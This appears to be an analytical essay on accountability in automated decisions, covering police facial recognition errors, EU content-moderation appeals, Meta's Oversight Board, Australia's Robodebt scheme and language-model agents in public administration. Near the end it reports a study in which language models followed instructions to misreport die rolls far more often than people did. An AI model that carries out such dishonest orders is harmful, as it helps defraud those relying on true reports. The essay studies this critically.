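Someone whom a police camera wrongly flags finds out when an officer approaches them. Most people who pass the cameras learn only what they read on a sign. The software deletes the facial template of anyone who doesn't match the watchlist, so the police have no record to show a passer-by who later asks what they did with his face. People on the watchlist may not get an answer either, since police can withhold information that would harm an investigation.

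Shaun Thompson, who sued the Metropolitan Police, learned of his false match when officers stopped him near London Bridge in February 2024. He showed them identification and they eventually let him go. He had little to correct afterwards, because the watchlist photograph was an accurate picture of another man and the police held no false entry about Thompson. If he looks enough like that man, the same software could flag him again when the police next use the cameras with that photograph on the watchlist.

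Deleting facial recognition data quickly protects the privacy of the person flagged, but it can also make a complaint harder. The British Transport Police, for example, erase the image behind an alert within 24 hours, so a person who wants evidence of how similar the two matched faces were has to act fast.

Searches of stored pictures are even less visible. The people whose photographs come up as possible matches normally hear nothing unless officers pursue them.

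Robert Williams learned that a face recognition search had led police to him only after they arrested him. In October 2018, a camera in a Detroit shop filmed a man stealing watches. Five months later, the state police searched for the thief's face among other photographs, and an old driving-licence picture of Williams came up. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams out of a set of six photos. Police arrested him at home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, detectives showed him the pictures, and one remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. If the contractor had picked a different photo, Williams might never have known about the search.

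Prosecutors dropped the case against Williams within weeks, but changing the police's rules took a lawsuit and four more years. In the meantime, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another facial recognition search. Williams received $300,000 in the June 2024 settlement, which also bars the city's police from arresting anyone based on a facial recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. The police also had to review earlier cases.

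A wrongful stop or arrest is over by the time anyone complains, so there is no decision left to reverse. This may be why the best-known facial recognition cases led to new rules rather than reversals. Ed Bridges won his case against South Wales Police although he had not been misidentified. But such cases depend on a few people with support from lawyers and campaign groups, and a settlement in Detroit binds only Detroit.

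### Locked out of an account

Suppose a social network's software mistakes the account of a baker in Lyon for a fake one and closes it. Under the Digital Services Act, the company must tell her which rule it applied, which facts it relied on, and whether software made the decision. She has at least six months to complain to the company for free, and might send proof of her identity or photographs of her shop. Qualified staff must supervise the complaint process, so the company can't leave the answer to software alone.

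If the company refuses, she can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs her little or nothing and should normally take no more than 90 days. The company must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's decision. A court can issue a binding order, though a lawsuit may cost more than the account is worth to her. Even if she gets the account back after two months, she has still lost the orders she would have received in that time.

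The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. According to heise online's *50 million times right*, the Commission sees this as proof that the era of unchecked arbitrariness by platforms is ending. The reversals could equally show how often platforms get things wrong.

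### Why 30% is not the error rate

The Commission did not say how many decisions the platforms made in total. At its peak in 2025, the public database held six months of statements, about 65 times the number of appeals made in two years. But product listings dominate the database, so dividing the number of reversals by the number of statements would give a tiny and fairly meaningless percentage.

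The reversal rate doesn't reveal the error rate either, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong, a the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and b the share of correctly treated users who appeal. If reviewers reverse every wrong decision they see and no others, the reversal rate r is

r = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b).

Solving for the error rate gives

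e = (r × b) / (r × b + (1 − r) × a).

With r fixed at 30%, the error rate could be almost anything.

| Wrongly treated users who appeal | Correctly treated users who appeal | Error rate among all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 5% | 30% |
| 2% | 4% | 46% |

The top row seems likely for ordinary users, since people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to complain. The bottom row could apply to spam, if spammers appeal automatically and honest users give up. Real reviewers also make mistakes, and they sometimes reverse a decision that was sensible on the facts available because the user has sent new evidence. To measure the error rate, a platform would have to draw a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody appealed, and have people check them.

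The out-of-court bodies handle an even more selective group of complaints, from users who cared enough to go outside the company. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That is roughly one dispute for every 23,000 internal appeals, assuming the 165 million appeals were spread evenly over the two years, although those appeals also covered other platforms.

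A successful appeal normally leaves the rules unchanged. Platforms nearly always act under their own terms, so the reviewer usually decides whether the company applied its rule correctly. The reversal may affect later decisions if the company uses it to retrain its classifier, but the user who appealed has no right to demand that. If the same software closes someone else's account, that person has to file their own appeal.

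### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board, which can review both individual cases and the rules behind them. The board began accepting cases in 2020 and is made up of outside experts paid through a trust that Meta funds. Users who have lost an appeal on Facebook or Instagram can ask it to take their case. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them.

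Very few users get a decision from the Board. In 2023 they sent it about 400,000 appeals, and it published 53 decisions, or about one for every 7,500 appeals. It chooses cases that raise wider questions, so it would be unlikely to take up a plain mistake about a bakery. It ruled on posts for years before taking up its first case about a permanently disabled account in January 2026.

The Board has led Meta to change its automated moderation at least once. In October 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although Meta's rules allowed this in posts about breast cancer symptoms. After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board decided the case anyway and recommended improvements to the software. Meta then changed the software to recognise text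 about breast cancer in pictures, so that it would send more of these posts to a human reviewer before removing them.

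## Does automation concentrate control over policy?

Automation can concentrate control over a policy because fewer people have to cooperate to carry it out. Suppose a welfare ministry orders its 1,000 caseworkers to stop the benefits of anyone who misses an appointment. Some caseworkers find the order cruel and record the appointment as kept. Others delay the case or ask their union whether the order is legal. If 10% of the caseworkers don't carry out the order, roughly 10% of the people who missed an appointment keep their benefits, and the ministry may never notice.

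If software applies the rule, the ministry needs perhaps five people to specify, program and approve the change, which then takes effect for everybody at once. If each of the five has the same 10% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and then no one keeps their benefits. In the other 41% of cases, somebody's objection would protect everyone if it could stop the change, but a manager can usually give the work to someone else, and replacing one programmer is much easier than replacing 100 caseworkers.

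Automation gives more power to whoever controls the settings. The people affected lose an informal check, the staff's ability to deviate from policy, which no law had guaranteed them. How much they lose depends on how much freedom the staff had. In "effectively automated" services, where employees can deviate but seldom do, this check was already weak.

### Rules that change on the way into code

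*Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article by the US law professor Danielle Citron, examined the computer systems that American agencies used for welfare, child support and similar programmes. Citron argued that programmers routinely change the substance of a rule when they translate it into code. The altered rule is in effect a new policy, which the public never sees or debates, and the programmers have no authority to make policy.

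US agencies traditionally gave a person notice and a chance to be heard before deciding their case, and published a proposal for public comment before making a rule for many people. According to Citron, automated systems decide individual cases and make rules at the same time, and follow neither procedure properly. A claimant may get a notice that explains too little to make a challenge worthwhile. If she asks for a hearing anyway, the hearing officer may assume that the computer is right. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas did not record the facts and rules behind each step, so a reviewer could not reconstruct a decision.

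US courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by weighing its cost against its benefit, and Citron thought this test worked badly for software. For example, an expert might charge $50,000 to work out why a program had stopped one woman's food stamps, worth $2,000. The expense looks absurd for a single claimant, but it comes to $5 each if the same mistake affects 10,000 people. Her hearing, however, covers only her own case.

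Citron also wrote that Texas expected automation to let it cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years, and that IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been hard to automate. An agency that prefers rules a computer can apply may therefore give up discretion before any software is written.

In Citron's account, some control passes to programmers by accident, and the agency loses track of its own policy. She proposed better records, notice and testing rather than a return to paper. In a later article, *The Automated Administrative State*, Citron and Ryan Calo also rejected denying agencies modern technology, but argued that agencies should adopt a tool only if it strengthens their legitimacy.

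### Governments that need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the much larger claim that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Its officials use some judgment in interpreting the law, and its police can refuse an order. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services.

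AI could weaken all of these ties. If a state collected most of its revenue from the profits of AI systems, it would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and can therefore ignore taxpayers. They also expect governments to prefer AI administrators because, if successfully controlled, such systems would not take bribes, build their own power or challenge orders out of personal conviction. Elections could continue while officials and politicians relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the law.

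The later steps are more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to speed up losses in others, for example when companies that profit from AI use their money to shape regulation. Eventually, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The narrower claim about officials doesn't need that assumption, because a government can replace thousands of their judgments with a very simple program, as Australia's did.

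### How Robodebt invented debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services reclaimed welfare payments through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. A royal commission (a public inquiry) led by Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers' reports to the tax office may give only one figure for a whole year. The department had long compared these figures with what recipients declared. Each year its compliance officers examined about 20,000 files with large differences. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide details of the payments.

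Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the difference themselves, normally online. If they didn't, or if they only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. It then claimed back any benefit that someone with that income should not have received. The scheme also added a 10% penalty to debts.

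In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and recipients lose 50 cents for every dollar they earn above $150. A student works for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, earns $2,000 in each and claims nothing. She then returns to university, earns nothing and correctly receives $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights.

Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the software divides by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, she should have lost (1,000 − 150) × 0.5, or $425, of each payment. Although she owes nothing, the software calculates a debt of 13 × 425, or $5,525, which the penalty raises to $6,077.50.

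The next table compares her with a man who really earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming the benefit for 13 of those fortnights.

| | Student | Man who hid his pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay reported for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Actual pay in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Averaged pay in each fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Debt the software finds, before the penalty | $5,525 | $5,525 |
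| Debt actually owed | $0 | $5,525 |

The annual figure is the same for both, so no calculation based on it alone can tell them apart, but a compliance officer with the payslips could. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explains at Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In a pilot the next year, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them. The department then left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters to push people online. It asked about earnings from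 up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### What staff and tribunals said

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefits law, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with it. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a brief stating that the scheme would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Most of the politicians who formally approved the policy therefore didn't know its central rule.

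Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor in early 2016. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, that the government was raising debts that did not exist. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* quotes her as warning, "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers". Nobody acted on the email, and she resigned that July, according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports that another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is suing the government over mistreatment that she says followed her complaints.

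Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister says the tribunal found against the use of averaging in 424 cases. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions that might make it unlawful. So recipients won about four in five of these cases.

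The department obeyed each ruling in the individual case and kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions and the department never appealed the rulings that rejected averaging. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read a key decision from March 2017, and that she told the commission nobody could read all 13,000 rulings the tribunal made each year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's later remark that the government could have avoided much of the distress by heeding the tribunal's rulings or appealing them.

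### Why it continued

The government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, and the commission described officials who would go to great lengths to deliver savings to ministers. Officials also misled people who might have stopped the scheme. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined Robodebt in 2017, Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman concluded that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report for years as proof.

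In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. The government asked its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, only after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court, and received the same answer in September 2019. It stopped raising debts by averaging alone that November. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

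The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice appeared to have changed. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, covered six people whom Holmes had referred to that body. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct, as the law defines it, by the other four, including Morrison and Campbell.

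Robodebt fits the argument about concentration in one respect. The officers who used to check each file would have prevented many false debts just by doing their job, and the scheme's savings depended on removing them from the process. Without income averaging, they could never have handled the 866,857 cases the scheme first planned to pursue.

It fits less well in another respect. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff, and from 2017 someone had to take a manual step before the software averaged a person's income. The averaging continued. The workers had no authority over the rule, so putting people back into the process did not restore the old check.

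A fairly small group of officials in two departments knew both the Robodebt rule and the legal doubts about it, and for a time they had more practical control over the policy than the Cabinet that had approved it. Chin and colleagues divide a working control loop into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. By early 2017 Robodebt's managers had complaints, press reports, staff warnings and tribunal rulings. The loop failed at the deciding step because they had reasons not to act on this information.

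### The case for a coded rule

Staff discretion protects people only when the staff are sympathetic to them. The Dutch official who gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew was using the same discretion as a caseworker who quietly spares a family. Discretion lets officials ignore generous laws as well as harsh ones, and a legislature could fairly object to both. Software that follows the law as written leaves less room for favours and bribes.

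Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein develop this reply in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argue that discrimination by a person is hard to prove because people hide their motives or don't know them, and an investigator can't rerun a manager's decision with the applicant's sex changed. An investigator can rerun an algorithm's decision this way, and can also examine the data it learned from and the outcome its designers told it to predict. For this to work, they add, the law must make designers keep these records and let investigators use them.

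The end of Robodebt supports them. Because one rule had produced the debts, the government could find the people it had wronged and pay them back. If thousands of officers had each misjudged files in their own way, many of the victims would have been impossible to identify. Before the first letter went out, the 2014 comparison had also shown that the rule was inaccurate, and it would have been harder to test the judgment of future staff in advance.

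A test of an automated rule leads to corrections only if someone outside the project has access to the rule, records are kept of who changed it and why, and a person with authority acts on the findings. Robodebt fell short on all three, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations on each.

| What correction needs | What happened in Robodebt | What the commission recommended |
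|---|---|---|
| Access to the rule | Debt notices did not explain the calculation | Make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts |
| Records of changes | Officials took averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and kept no minutes of early meetings | Set standards for documenting important decisions and discussions |
| Authority to act | The tribunal could cancel one debt at a time | Consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions; bring significant rulings to senior officials |

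The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. However, one recommendation was only that the government consider an audit body, which could monitor and audit schemes but not stop them. Access to the rules isn't enough either, since the Ombudsman examined Robodebt's business rules and still approved them, partly because he trusted the departments' account of the law. An auditor would need its own lawyers and programmers.

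### Agents that use judgment

Both sides of this argument assume that software follows fixed rules and people use judgment. That distinction is less clear for language-model agents. A programmer in 2008 could not easily code an instruction such as "cancel the debt if repaying it would cause hardship", but an agent can apply it as written. An agency therefore no longer has to drop a policy because it calls for discretion. Agents might also ask each employer for fortnightly figures, as the compliance officers did, but in hundreds of thousands of cases. That would largely remove the financial motive for averaging.

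However, as in content moderation, one model's interpretation would then apply to every case. If a manager adds an instruction to be sceptical about claims of hardship, every copy of the agent becomes more sceptical from the next case on. The change may look like a matter of tone, and the manager could make it without involving a legislature or even a programmer.

An AI agent could in principle refuse a bad order, as some caseworkers would. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). People who would earn more if higher die rolls were reported told another person or a language model what to report. The models were far more likely than the human agents to follow instructions to cheat outright. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. A game with small stakes differs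 greatly from work in a benefits office, and newer models may refuse more often. Even so, the result goes against the hope that AI agents will refuse bad orders as conscientious staff would, even if nobody plans for it.

When a model does refuse, it does so largely because of how its supplier trained it. The power to refuse then moves from public employees to a technology company, which claimants can't vote out. A government that dislikes the refusals can also look for a more compliant model.

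Agents also change the argument that automation makes decisions easier to audit. An auditor can give an agent the same file many times and alter one fact, which is impossible with a caseworker. But anyone who read Robodebt's averaging rule could see what was wrong with it, whereas an agent's written instructions don't determine what it will do. The auditor has to rely on samples. If 3,000 representative test cases produce no wrongful refusals, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 870 people in a scheme of Robodebt's planned size. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the agency has to log the model, instructions and data behind each decision and repeat the tests after every update.

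Few institutions have gone this far yet, and hardly any firms in the Bank of England's survey gave their agents a high degree of autonomy. An agency that does hand over such decisions could replace the check it removes, for example by having the agent report every case in which the rule seems to conflict with the law. Those reports could go to a tribunal or an outside auditor as well as to the agency's own managers, whereas Colleen Taylor's warning went only to her superiors.
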